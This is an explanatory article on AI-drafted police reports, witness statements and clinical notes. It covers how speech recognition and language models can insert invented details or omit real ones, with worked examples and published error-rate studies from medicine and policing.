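# AI-drafted official records and how invented details become evidence

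## What are AI-drafted official records, and who uses them?

An official record is a document that a police officer, clinician or other public employee makes at work and that others later rely on as an account of what happened. In a growing number of workplaces, software now writes the first draft. A microphone records a traffic stop or medical appointment, speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and a large language model (an AI system, trained on text, that writes by repeatedly predicting likely next words) turns the transcript into a report or note. The officer or doctor reads the draft, edits it as needed and signs it. The document is then the signer's own account, even where the software generated most of the words.

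### The records and the people who read them

A police report has form fields for details such as names and times, and a prose narrative of what happened. AI tools write the narrative. The routine kind of report, an incident report, may cover a call that never leads to an arrest. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, the report is generally the only written record of the encounter. Prosecutors consult it when they decide on a charge, insurers when they work out who was liable for a crash, and investigators when someone accuses the officer of misconduct. Officers also typically rely on it to get the details right when they testify at trial, which may be months or years after the event.

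Nearly all criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas rather than trials, so the police report is often the main account that resolves a case, according to the criminologists Fradella and White (2026) in *AI is writing police reports*. For minor crimes, it is sometimes the only testimony a judge sees, the law professor Andrew Ferguson told the Associated Press reporters Murphy and O'Brien (2024) in *Cops are using AI to write reports*. Officers who must explain a stop or a frisk in writing also have to think about the legal limits on it, and supervisors who read the reports can spot officers who don't know those limits. The ACLU of Missouri opposes AI drafting partly for this reason in *AI Generated Police Reports Raise Concerns Around Transparency, Bias*.

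A witness statement records someone else's account. In England and Wales it goes on a standard form, the MG11, and its first important reader is whoever decides whether to charge the suspect: the police for less serious offences, the Crown Prosecution Service for the rest. Prosecutors ask whether there is enough admissible and reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. Calder, Oswald and colleagues trace these stages in *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) and note that over 90% of criminal cases in England and Wales end in the magistrates' courts, which sit without a jury.

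A clinical note records a consultation for the next clinician who treats the patient, and professional regulators require one. It also provides information for other paperwork, such as referral letters and insurance claims.

All these documents need a person who will answer for them. That person signs off by reviewing the draft and adopting it as their own account. Rick Smith, the chief executive of Axon, which makes the Taser and dominates the US market for police body cameras, told Murphy and O'Brien that prosecutors fear an officer will say on the stand, "The AI wrote that, I didn't."

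### How AI gets into the drafting

Axon's Draft One is the best-known tool that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. The company unveiled it in April 2024 and built it on the model behind ChatGPT. It uses only the audio. Axon also tried having software describe the video, but dropped the idea after some descriptions were insensitive about the people in them. Truleo, a smaller company, sells Field Notes, which works in much the same way, according to the US Justice Department's community policing office (COPS Office, 2025). The officer picks an incident category and gets a draft with prompts to fill in. For a domestic call, the prompts cover injuries and any children, including their names and birth dates. Mark43 (2026) offers a report-writing tool inside the systems that agencies already use. Police in Heber City, Utah, tried both Draft One and a rival, Code Four, according to the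 SmarterArticles blog post *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026).

Other tools work from what the officer supplies afterwards. The officer types in the relevant facts or answers questions in a spoken interview with the software, and the model turns this input into a narrative. Draft One can also work this way. Where the agency allows it, an officer can skip the recording, press "Narrate Instead" and talk. Axon doesn't store what the officer says at that point, so there may be no recording to check the report against.

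The usual tool in clinics is the ambient scribe, which listens to a conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note. Social workers use similar tools. *For the record*, a research review by O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), describes how ambient scribes work. A microphone captures the consultation, speech recognition produces a transcript that separates the speakers, and a language model drafts the note, sometimes with the patient's existing record as context. The clinician then approves the note for the electronic health record. In one comparison of products, the first draft for a 15-minute appointment took about a minute.

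British police are testing a wider range of drafting jobs. Calder and colleagues list 15 policing tasks that language models could take on within five years, many of them already in trials. The tasks include translating witness interviews and turning interview transcripts into chronological statements. Hertfordshire Constabulary has run a proof of concept that produces MG11 witness statements.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that some police officers already use free public chatbots, which can expose confidential details if the provider trains its models on what users type. Police leaders described similar use to the National Policing Institute, a US research organization, at a meeting in April 2026. The institute's paper *The AI Adoption Strategy Gap in Policing* (2026) quotes one of them as saying of officers and deputies, "They may not be using it with anybody's approval.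 But they are using it."

### From recording to signature

In Oklahoma City in 2024, Sergeant Matt Gilmore and his police dog, Gunner, spent nearly an hour searching for a group of suspects while his body camera ran. Writing the report would normally have taken him another 30 to 45 minutes, but Draft One, an AI tool, produced one in eight seconds. The report included the color of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned and Gilmore didn't remember hearing.

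An officer who does the same today goes through roughly these steps, which come from Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026):

1. The officer records the call and, ideally, talks. Axon advises officers to describe what they see, to repeat back what people tell them and to translate aloud, because the draft can't include anything that nobody said.
2. The officer stops the camera. The audio uploads and the software transcribes it, and five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft.
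3. The officer chooses one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the level of the charge, whether there was an arrest, and a length, from about 200 words to about 800. By default Draft One refuses felonies and arrests. Agencies can lift that block: the police chief in Boulder, Colorado, told the COPS Office that his department uses the tool for everything.
4. The officer adds details by voice or keyboard, or presses "Skip and Generate Draft".
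5. The officer reads the draft and either discards it or inserts it into the report. Then comes the editing: checking the name and date, filling in bracketed placeholders where the audio lacked something, and adding what the officer saw.
6. The officer types their name under a statement. In Axon's default wording the signer has reviewed the report in detail, believes it matches their recollection and is willing to testify to its accuracy. The report then goes to a supervisor, or the officer pastes the text into the department's own records system.

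The software enforces only some of these steps. It rejects a report that still contains placeholders, and it asks for the typed name, though an officer can copy up to half of a draft in short pieces before that request appears. An agency can also choose to have Draft One plant absurd sentences for the officer to find, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, or to require changes to between 10% and 40% of the words. When an administrator creates a new user role, people in that role can by default read transcripts and generate drafts from them, but they can't play the recordings until someone grants them access.

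Police officers in Aurora, Colorado, usually paste the AI draft into a Word document and revise it before moving it into the records system, a city spokesman told Westword.

The provenance record is the evidence, kept afterwards, of which source, software and person each part of a document came from. Axon's logs cover part of this by showing who requested a draft, which recordings went into it and who signed. The original draft, which could be compared with the signed version, is kept only if the agency has turned on a setting that is off by default.

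### How many agencies and clinics use it

Nobody has a good count of the police departments that use AI to draft reports. Axon declined to tell Murphy and O'Brien how many departments had Draft One in 2024. The best current figure, from Fradella and White in December 2026, is hundreds of departments across the United States. The country has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, each of which decides for itself whether to use AI, so these could still be a small minority. They could employ a larger share of officers if big departments are buying first. Local television reporter Jones (2026) found in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI for reports.

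Several other published figures are easy to mistake for measures of AI report drafting. Axon reported in its *2025 Annual Report* that more than 500 agencies went live on Axon Assistant, but that is a separate product, a voice assistant in the body camera that also translates and answers policy questions. Axon also reported about $750 million in first-year bookings for its AI package, but Draft One is only one item in it. Departments can add the package to Axon's bundle of Tasers, body cameras and evidence software. The bundle's top tier and the AI package together cost $549 a month, according to CUNY's *Axon Trades Tasers for Tech in Software and AI Push* (2025). In a software vendor's survey, 23% of public safety professionals said they use AI in daily work, a figure that covers any purpose, including email, and half of agencies had no AI policy (PowerDMS, *New report finds public safety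 agencies are adopting AI*).

The National Policing Institute's 83% is the least reliable of these figures as a national estimate. It is the share of agencies at the April meeting that had formally deployed at least one AI tool of any kind. Only thirteen agencies attended, mostly from the West Coast, and Microsoft hosted the event and helped pay for it. No whole number out of 13 gives 83%, so the institute was probably counting people rather than agencies. None of these figures would reliably include officers who use a chatbot on a personal phone. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Justice Department to track use nationally and report on it every year, which would at least show how many departments use the tools.

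Ambient scribes are used widely enough in ordinary health care that NHS England has issued guidance on deploying them. Most of the studies that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed date from 2023 or later, and they suspect that adoption in dentistry is already outpacing evaluation. In one study of general practitioners, 59% routinely asked patients for consent and 66% had read the terms and conditions, which suggests that some took up the tools casually. These findings indicate that use is spreading, but they don't measure the share of clinics or clinicians using the tools. The two markets are also starting to overlap, since Axon (2026) told investors that Draft One is expanding into health care.

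### The case for drafting by machine

Vendors mainly argue that their tools reduce paperwork, which is a real problem for police. The Federation of American Scientists cites a survey in which 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports and 14% spent more than four. Many departments can't fill their vacancies. Smith says that people join the police to do police work and hate spending half the day on data entry. Axon says that less typing means less overtime, fewer resignations and faster responses to calls.

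When Axon launched Draft One in 2024, it said the software cut report-writing time by 82%, policing researcher Ian Adams recalls in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). By October 2026, Axon was claiming on its website that the software cut the time by half, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). Some departments report similar savings. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, told KQED that reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without it. However, Adams's own randomized trial found no time saved.

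The second argument, which usually gets less attention than it deserves, is that the records themselves get better. A microphone doesn't miss details through fatigue or inattention, and it caught the color of that car. Prompts remind an officer to ask about children in the house. Records written by people often leave things out. O'Kane and colleagues cite a nursing study in which half of the patient problems that staff discussed aloud never reached the written record. Clinicians also report being able to look at the patient instead of the keyboard, and in the largest survey in the review, the share who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% with ambient scribes. Ferguson, who worries about AI drafts, grants that officers' own reports have flaws and that it's an open question which kind is more reliable.

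A more detailed record is better only if the details are true. Axon says it has turned down the model's "creativity dial" so that drafts stick to the transcript. Jason Lucas, an Oklahoma City detective who uses the tool, made a stronger claim to the COPS Office: "Everything the AI–generated report says was heard; it's not creating evidence."

Drafts can fall short of that in two ways. An omission is something relevant in the source material that the record leaves out. In Lucas's own department, a draft included the words of an English-speaking victim but no dialogue for the other person, who spoke no English. An invented detail, which AI researchers usually call a hallucination, is a statement in the record that nothing in the source material supports. Fradella and White describe a case, reported by Australia's ABC News in October 2026, from an officer who was testing Draft One on an old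 incident. According to the draft, a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. The officer found that the woman had said on the body-camera footage that there were "no threats or anything like that".

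## How does something that never happened get into a draft?

That false threat got into the draft somewhere between the microphone and the officer's screen. Software transcribes the sound, labels the speakers and drafts the narrative, and each stage can add something false. Errors also carry over, because each stage works from the previous one's output, and a guess in a transcript can look just like a word that someone spoke clearly.

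### Sound from the wrong source

In December 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing Draft One and its rival Code Four when one of the drafts described an officer turning into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel explained in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* that Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background at the scene and that the film's dialogue had ended up in the report. The story spread in January 2026 through articles such as Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog*.

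Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog* (2026) blames Draft One, but FOX 13 News didn't identify the product. The timing fits Code Four at least as well, since the department began testing it that same month. The reporter then watched Keel stage a mock traffic stop, and the resulting draft had nothing magical in it but still needed corrections.

The speech recognition may have worked perfectly in the frog case, since the microphone did pick up those lines from a film on television. An officer in the room discounts a television without thinking about it, but in a transcript, the film's dialogue looks the same as what people in the room said. The frog was a lucky outcome, because a crime drama might have added a threat or a gun to the draft.

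Customers of Draft One have reported similar trouble with loud places and with unrelated talk such as police radio chatter, according to the American Civil Liberties Union analyst Stanley (2024), in *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports*. He also notes that a microphone can pick up relevant words that the officer never heard, as it did with the color of the suspects' car in Oklahoma City. Suppose an officer searches someone without good reason, and the recording contains a bystander's remark that would have justified the search, but the officer didn't hear it. If the draft includes the remark, the report implies that the officer knew about it at the time, which gives a false account of why the officer acted even though the words were really spoken.

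### Words that nobody spoke

Speech recognition software has always misheard people. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) describes an older dictation system that turned "normal vascular flow" into "no vascular flow", and the patient had an unnecessary procedure. Cardiologists at OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam, found stranger errors in their ambient scribe's drafts. The stomach drug pantoprazole became *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", and the heart drug nebivolol became a patient's report of "geen lol", or "no fun". Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, remark that no human scribe would have written "plant care".

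These mistakes start from a sound that resembles the result. Newer recognisers can also write whole sentences that correspond to no sound. The best-studied case is Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022. It remains the most downloaded of the open recognisers compared in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). The company Nabla built a medical transcription tool on Whisper, and the tool was used for more than 7 million doctor visits, according to reporting cited in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026).

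Whisper has two parts. One converts the sound into numbers, and the other, which works like a language model, writes the text one piece at a time. Put simply, it picks each next word according to

P(next word | sound, words so far),

the probability of that word given both the recording and the text already written. Clear speech makes one word far more probable than the rest. Silence or an engine's roar carries almost no information about words, so the expression shrinks to

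P(next word | words so far),

which is what an ordinary text generator computes. The output is then a fluent continuation of the previous sentence. To leave a pause blank, the model has to stop writing, and Zolkepli describes stopping as the thing it does worst.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) made this problem widely known. In April and May 2023, the researchers used Whisper to transcribe 13,140 short recordings of people telling stories and answering interview questions. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers looked for passages that differed between runs, because invented text tends to come out differently each time, and checked those passages by hand. They found that Whisper had invented text for 187 recordings, about 1.4% of the total. The true figure was probably higher, since the method missed any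 invention that came out the same twice.

Most of these transcripts were accurate up to the point where Whisper began inventing text. One speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added a "blood-soaked stroller". Another speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that he killed a number of people. The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful because they contained violence, made-up facts about people, or false signs of authority such as a web address. Other transcripts ended with thanks to the audience for watching, as online videos do.

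Whisper was more likely to invent text when speakers paused more. It did so in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others, and the recordings with invented text had a larger share of time without speech. In a follow-up by the same team, Mei and colleagues found that background noise also raised the odds. People who are hurt, drunk or searching for words in a second language also pause a lot, and police officers meet many of them, but neither study tested those groups.

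OpenAI improved the software. When Koenecke and colleagues retried the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced inventions. The team also ran the recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That was a weak test, because the recordings were ones on which Whisper had failed, and the other services might fail on different recordings. The follow-up study used a broader set of recordings and again found inventions only in Whisper's output, but the study's transcripts date from October 2023.

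Newer evidence suggests that speech recognisers from companies other than OpenAI also invent text. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven recognisers, three of them made by Nvidia, on recordings of companies' calls with investors. Paid annotators marked any text that matched nothing in the audio. All seven invented text, in 21% to 44% of the clips. The researchers had chosen clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so ordinary rates would be much lower. But invented text also appeared in transcripts that were otherwise nearly perfect.

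Many of the inventions were short and ordinary, such as "okay", "thank you" and "yes". These are mostly harmless in a business call, but an invented "okay" or "yes" would matter a great deal in a recording where an officer has just asked for permission to search a car.

How often a recogniser invents text depends heavily on the recording. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports that several recent recognisers invented text in well under 1% of samples on most standard speech tests. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that recent recognisers wrote text for a quarter or more of recordings that contained only noise. Zolkepli found that one of the main versions of Whisper wrote words for 62% of clips of an empty room and 97% of clips of music. Finished products may do better, because developers can reduce the problem by adding a filter that checks whether anyone is speaking before the audio reaches the recogniser.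 But body-camera footage has long stretches of wind, traffic and footsteps, so tests on clean speech will make the problem look smaller than it is.

Training a speech recogniser to write nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper, adapted for Malay, wrote words for only 9% of clips of non-speech sounds, compared with 90% for a standard version. But it also recovered just 41% of phrases that people had spoken, compared with 70%. Zolkepli reduced both kinds of error by training on audio without speech together with computer-generated speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting model still wrote words for 48% of a set of real recordings that contained no voice.

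*Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) also tested Whisper on police footage. It did well on routine traffic stops, but in chaotic scenes it repeated phrases or missed key details. When two sizes of the model were compared, about a third of the words in one transcript were missing from the other. The researchers took the wordier transcript to be more complete, but it could equally have contained more invented words, because the comparison didn't check either transcript against the audio.

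### The right words from the wrong person

Software also has to work out who said what. In a clinic, pain the patient mentions is a complaint, but pain the doctor mentions may be an examination finding. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out that a wrong speaker label can turn one into the other. After a fight between two men, attributing "I swung first" to the wrong one misidentifies the aggressor, even if every word is transcribed correctly.

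Some developers use a language model to repair the labels afterwards. Calder and colleagues warn that a model not trained for this job can introduce more errors than it removes. In *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025), the best combinations of models reduced average word errors by only 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points on two sets of medical conversations. In the same tests, software transcribed doctors more accurately than patients in all three collections covered, so errors in a consultation are more likely to affect the words of the patient, who doesn't sign the note. Speech recognition also makes more errors with Black speakers than with white ones, according to Topaz and colleagues.

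### Filling gaps with what usually happens

The language model that writes the draft uses invented lines in the transcript the same way it uses real ones. *Beyond WER* (2026) shows how this can happen. In a clean recording, a patient described a dull ache in the right ankle. With background noise, the transcript also contained a question about blood in the patient's stool and the sentence "I take Metformin" (a diabetes drug). A note drafted from that transcript can list symptoms and medication that the patient never mentioned. Checking the note against the transcript would not reveal the error, because the invented details would appear in both.

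The model can also add details that aren't in the transcript. It predicts the most likely text, which usually restates the transcript where it is explicit, but where there is a gap may be whatever similar reports normally contain. Prediction alone doesn't separate the two cases, since a detail can be likely either because this witness said it or because witnesses often do.

Hertfordshire Constabulary piloted an AI tool called ADA that drafted witness statements from recorded video interviews with victims of domestic abuse. One statement contained the words "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although Calder and colleagues report that nobody had described the woman during the interview. Witness statements very often describe people, and average height and brown hair are safe guesses.

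ADA also changed the witnesses' language. In *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) found that it used words witnesses don't normally use and wrote in a mostly academic style, although a statement is supposed to be in the witness's own words, including any swearing. They tested only the first version, and a revised one was ready for trials by the time they reported. Replacing an obscenity with something milder changes the evidence, because whether an assault or a threat took place may depend on exactly what somebody said.

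The Amsterdam cardiologists found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft. The patient had described a history of cancer, but a cardiologist wouldn't normally give that advice. Notes usually end with advice, patients with cancer often have chemotherapy, and doctors often tell them to continue it. The model probably combined these patterns into a recommendation that no one had made.

Software makers can reduce the randomness of a model's output, usually through a setting called temperature. Axon's "creativity dial" is presumably this setting. At a high temperature, the model sometimes picks less likely words, and at zero it nearly always picks the most likely one. A low temperature should therefore help prevent wild inventions like a flying squirrel. It helps much less with a detail like brown hair, which is already a likely choice. Koenecke and colleagues left Whisper's temperature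 at its default of zero and still got the invented blood-soaked stroller.

Giving the model more context is a more promising remedy. The Amsterdam scribe can read the patient's chart, so when someone says "diuretic" it can look up the exact drug and dose. Meijer and de Jong found that notes improved with more context. But the chart may be out of date. If a patient stopped taking the drug last month, the note could still record a precise dose that nobody mentioned, and the official chart would support it.

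### Why the believable errors are worse

Anyone who reads a police report will recognize a frog in it as an error, but an invented detail like "average height and brown hair" could easily be true. To find that kind of error, a reader needs either the recording or a good memory of the interview.

Some evidence supports this. Barański and colleagues tested whether they could find invented text by measuring how improbable a language model rated each transcript, which should work if inventions read strangely. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the measure scored no more than 0.62. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tested whether language models could spot the inventions in Whisper's transcripts. When the models could compare each transcript with a correct one, the best result was 58.7% on a measure that penalises both missed inventions and false alarms. Without the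 correct version, it fell to 32.8%. Today's models would probably do better than the ones tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old and small. But the sentence about brown hair has the same words whether or not the witness said it, so even a better model may find no clue in the text alone.

News coverage gives a misleading picture of these errors because it includes only the ones somebody noticed. The frog was absurd enough for an officer to catch, but an invented hair color can easily go unnoticed. Better models may make the remaining errors harder to find, since they will probably stop producing obvious errors like "plant care" before they stop producing plausible ones.

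Reviewers can miss absurd errors too. Meijer and de Jong warn that clinicians easily overlook the typical mistakes of AI because they don't expect them. Specialists at the hospital were used to scanning a junior doctor's note quickly before signing it, and junior doctors make familiar kinds of mistakes.

### Forms that expect an answer

Many records have a fixed structure. Clinical notes often use four headings, known as SOAP: what the patient reports, what the clinician observes, the assessment and the plan. Suppose a patient describes a cough and the doctor doesn't listen to their chest. The note still has a heading for observations, where clinicians usually write something like "lungs clear" for a patient with a cough. A blank would be correct, but finished notes seldom have blanks there, so a model trained on them may be more likely to write a finding.

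Topaz and colleagues list examinations that never took place among the details AI scribes are known to invent. They don't trace these to templates, so that link is an inference, though it follows naturally from how the models work. A recording can't always show whether an examination took place, because a doctor may examine a patient without speaking, which would sound the same as no examination at all. "Lungs clear" could therefore be a lucky guess about an examination that did happen.

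Police software has templates too. Axon instructs the model on what a good police report looks like and which information to include. A length setting may have a similar effect to a form, because an officer who asks for 800 words about a short, quiet encounter is asking for more text than the recording can support. In Hertfordshire, ADA also drafted answers to a domestic abuse risk assessment from the same interview, and such forms can include questions about matters that never came up.

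The obvious fix is to let the model leave a blank, as Draft One does with its bracketed placeholders. How well this works depends on whether the model detects that something is missing and on the wording of its instructions, which can greatly change the output. For this reason, Stanley argued in 2024 that such instructions should be public.

### A constructed example: the hand near the pocket

In this made-up example, a police officer stops a man on a dark street. The man's hand is beside his jacket pocket but never goes in. The table shows what happens to this moment on its way into a report.

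| Stage | Content | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The officer says, "Your hand's right by your pocket. Keep it out where I can see it." The man answers, "It's just my phone." | None. The hand itself makes no sound, so the officer's remark is the only trace of where it was. |
| Transcript | The same words, with the correct speakers. | None. |
| AI draft | "The male reached into his jacket pocket. I ordered him to remove his hand, and he stated that he was retrieving his phone." | **The change arises here.** Nothing in the transcript supports "reached into", "remove" or "retrieving". |

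The microphone, the speech recognition and the speaker labels all worked. The language model added the movement, probably because hands and pockets appear together in police reports mainly when somebody reaches for something. Officers rarely record that a hand stayed where it was, so a model trained on such reports has very few examples of this.

The rest of the draft then changed to match. "Keep it out" became an order to remove the hand, which makes sense only if the hand was inside. The man's explanation of what was in his pocket became an explanation of what he was doing. The sentences now support one another, and each resembles a line in the transcript, so someone quickly comparing the draft with the transcript could easily miss the difference. The difference matters because a man reaching into his pocket gives an officer a much better reason to search him for a weapon.

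A careful draft would report that the officer said the man's hand was right by his pocket and told him to keep it where the officer could see it. It would quote the reply and leave a bracketed space for the officer to describe what the man did with his hand. The body camera's video might show this, but Draft One works only from the audio.

### A full page from a few facts

Everything so far assumes that the software has a recording to work from. The risk is different when an officer types a few facts into a general chatbot and asks for a complete report. With a recording, a 20-minute encounter might yield a 3,000-word transcript, which a drafting tool condenses to 300 words, mostly by leaving things out. Every sentence could in principle have a source. If the officer instead types "man refused to leave store, pushed me, arrested" and asks for 300 words, the chatbot has only eight words to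 work from, and nearly everything else has to come from patterns the model has learned about what such reports contain.

A typical report might include how many times the officer asked the man to leave, whether the officer warned him, how he was standing and which hand he pushed with. These details later help people judge whether the arrest and any use of force were justified. The chatbot can supply all of them without making an error in the usual sense, since the officer asked for a full report and got one. Federal officers in the United States have used ChatGPT in accounts of their confrontations with protesters, according to Techdirt. Tools that work from an officer's spoken summary fall in between, depending on how much the officer says and how closely the software keeps to it.

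Chatbots can also supply the facts that a draft starts from. In 2025, West Midlands Police in England contributed intelligence to a decision to ban fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match. The intelligence included an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. According to Calder and colleagues, the chief constable later told a parliamentary committee that the false result came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Until then, the force had believed that someone found it on Google.

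## How often do drafts contain invented or missing details?

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study AI summaries of medical text, reports published rates of invented content from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that range reflects differences in software quality, but much of it probably comes from how the researchers measured errors. Some studies count errors per sentence, others count them per note, and some only ask staff whether they have ever seen a made-up detail. Nearly all the careful counts come from medicine, and hardly anyone has counted errors in police drafts.

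### Sentence by sentence

The 1.47% comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. The researchers work for Tortus, a company that sells an AI scribe. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, varying the instructions or the drafting steps, and produced 450 notes. Two doctors read each note against its transcript and flagged every sentence that the transcript didn't support. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

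The doctors flagged 191 of 12,999 sentences as inventions. They judged 84 of these (44%) to be major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. Fabrications made up 43% of the inventions. Another 30% were negations, where the note contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. Major inventions were most common in the plan, which sets out what colleagues and patients should do next.

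To count omissions, the doctors checked the transcripts instead. Out of 49,590 sentences, they found 1,712 that were clinically relevant but missing from the notes, which gives the published omission rate of 3.45%. That rate isn't comparable with the 1.47% invention rate, because transcripts also contain greetings and small talk that no note should include. Dividing both totals by the 450 notes is fairer, and gives 0.42 inventions and 3.8 omissions per note, or about nine omissions for every invention.

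The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study had 286 major omissions and 84 major inventions, so a patient was more likely to have something important left out than made up. The study concludes that inventions are more likely to cause harm, which is true of any single error, since 44% of inventions were major compared with 17% of omissions.

The instructions greatly affected how many details the model invented. In one experiment, GPT-4 first broke the transcript into a list of facts and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 54 inventions in 25 notes, compared with 9 when the model wrote the note directly from structured instructions. One of the best set-ups had only 3 inventions in 25 notes and no major omissions. All of these results came from the same model with its temperature at zero, so a scribe's error rate depends on much more than which model it uses.

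The 1.47% also covers only the last stage of drafting. The model started from a written transcript, and the doctors checked its notes against that same transcript, so the figure excludes anything that speech recognition software might have misheard or invented.

### From a sentence to a whole note

Clinicians sign whole notes, so they need to know how many notes contain an invention. Suppose that each sentence has the same chance *p* of containing one, and that the sentences are independent, meaning that an invention in one makes an invention in another no more or less likely. The chance that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one invention is then

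1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1.47%, each sentence has a 98.53% chance of being free of inventions. The chance that all 40 sentences in a note are free of them is 0.9853⁴⁰, or about 55%, which leaves a 45% chance of at least one invention. The notes in the Tortus experiments averaged 29 sentences, for which the same formula gives 35%. If only major inventions are counted, *p* drops to 0.65% and the chance for a 40-sentence note drops to 23%.

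Inventions are probably not independent, though, because they tend to cluster. The fact-list experiment averaged more than two inventions per note, while some other set-ups averaged about one per eight notes. A noisy recording could affect many sentences in the same note. One false detail can also lead to others, as in the constructed example of the hand near the pocket.

If inventions cluster, the same number appear in fewer notes. If they always came in groups of three, a 40-sentence note would still contain 0.59 inventions on average, but its chance of containing any would fall from 45% to about 18%. So 45% is probably too high for this per-sentence rate. But the notes with inventions would contain more of them and be harder to check, because the false sentences could be consistent with one another.

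### Doctors rating their own drafts

A pilot at the University of California, Davis, counted errors by note, with real patients. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors who had volunteered to try an ambient scribe used it for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts for four types of error, and scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report these results:

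| Type of error | Drafts affected, out of 356 | Mild to moderate (1–3) | Serious (4–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 57 | 7 |
| Invented detail | 41 (11.5%) | 32 | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion (something really discussed, but misattributed or wrongly included) | 33 (9.3%) | 28 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 2 |

About two-thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problem, and 19 (5.3%) had at least one serious error. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which wasn't the doctor's plan. If the same share held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts would have contained a serious error over the two months. This estimate is rough because most of the doctors rated fewer drafts than the hospital had asked them to, and the drafts they skipped may have been different.

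As in the Tortus experiments, inventions were less common than omissions but more often serious (22% against 11%). Most errors of every type except bias were mild or moderate. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers of AI summaries of 100 emergency visits also judged that individual errors had low potential for harm on average.

The 11.5% figure is probably an underestimate. The doctors rated the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, so they could report only the inventions they noticed. The count also seems to leave out errors with a harm score of 0. One of those was advice about substance abuse that the doctor never gave. It may have been harmless to the patient, but it would mislead anyone who later used the note to check whether the doctor gave that advice. A harm score based on the patient's treatment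 will miss this kind of damage, which matters a lot in a document that may become evidence.

The scribe's vendor also measured how much doctors changed the drafts. In the 960 notes with data, the median share of words changed was 9%, and individual doctors' averages ranged from 2% to 69%. Doctors left 15% of the notes unchanged. These figures don't measure the error rate, because a doctor may leave a draft unchanged without reading it, or rewrite half of it only because they dislike the style.

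In a Hawaii pilot between December 2024 and February 2025, 79 clinicians used the scribe Abridge for more than 25,600 notes and rated 494 of them for accuracy on a five-point scale. According to the results table in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026), 200 notes got the top rating, 218 the next, 53 the middle one and 23 one of the two lowest. The share of rated notes counted as inaccurate is 5% if only the two lowest ratings count, 15% if the middle rating is included, and 60% if anything below the top rating counts.

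### Counting people instead of notes

In 2024, the public hospital service on Australia's Gold Coast gave 100 outpatient clinicians an ambient scribe for 16 weeks. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) surveyed them, and only 43 replied. Of those, 47%, or about 20 clinicians, reported invented content, and about four of those 20 said it happened frequently.

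This 47% doesn't show how many notes were wrong, because it is a share of people, each of whom had many chances to see an error. The clinicians used the scribe in 7,499 consultations, or 75 each on average. If just one note in 120 contained an invention that its clinician noticed, someone with 75 notes would have a 47% chance of seeing at least one. The survey result is therefore compatible with a rate below 1% of notes. At the UC Davis rate of 11.5%, nearly everyone with 75 notes would have seen an invention. Use also varied widely (paediatricians averaged 132 consultations and orthopaedic staff 7), and people who had seen something odd may have been more willing to reply.

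Clinicians reported finding invented medications, drug allergies, weights, blood pressures, living arrangements and smoking habits in AI drafts. Most of these have a standard place in a medical record, so the software may have been filling in expected headings.

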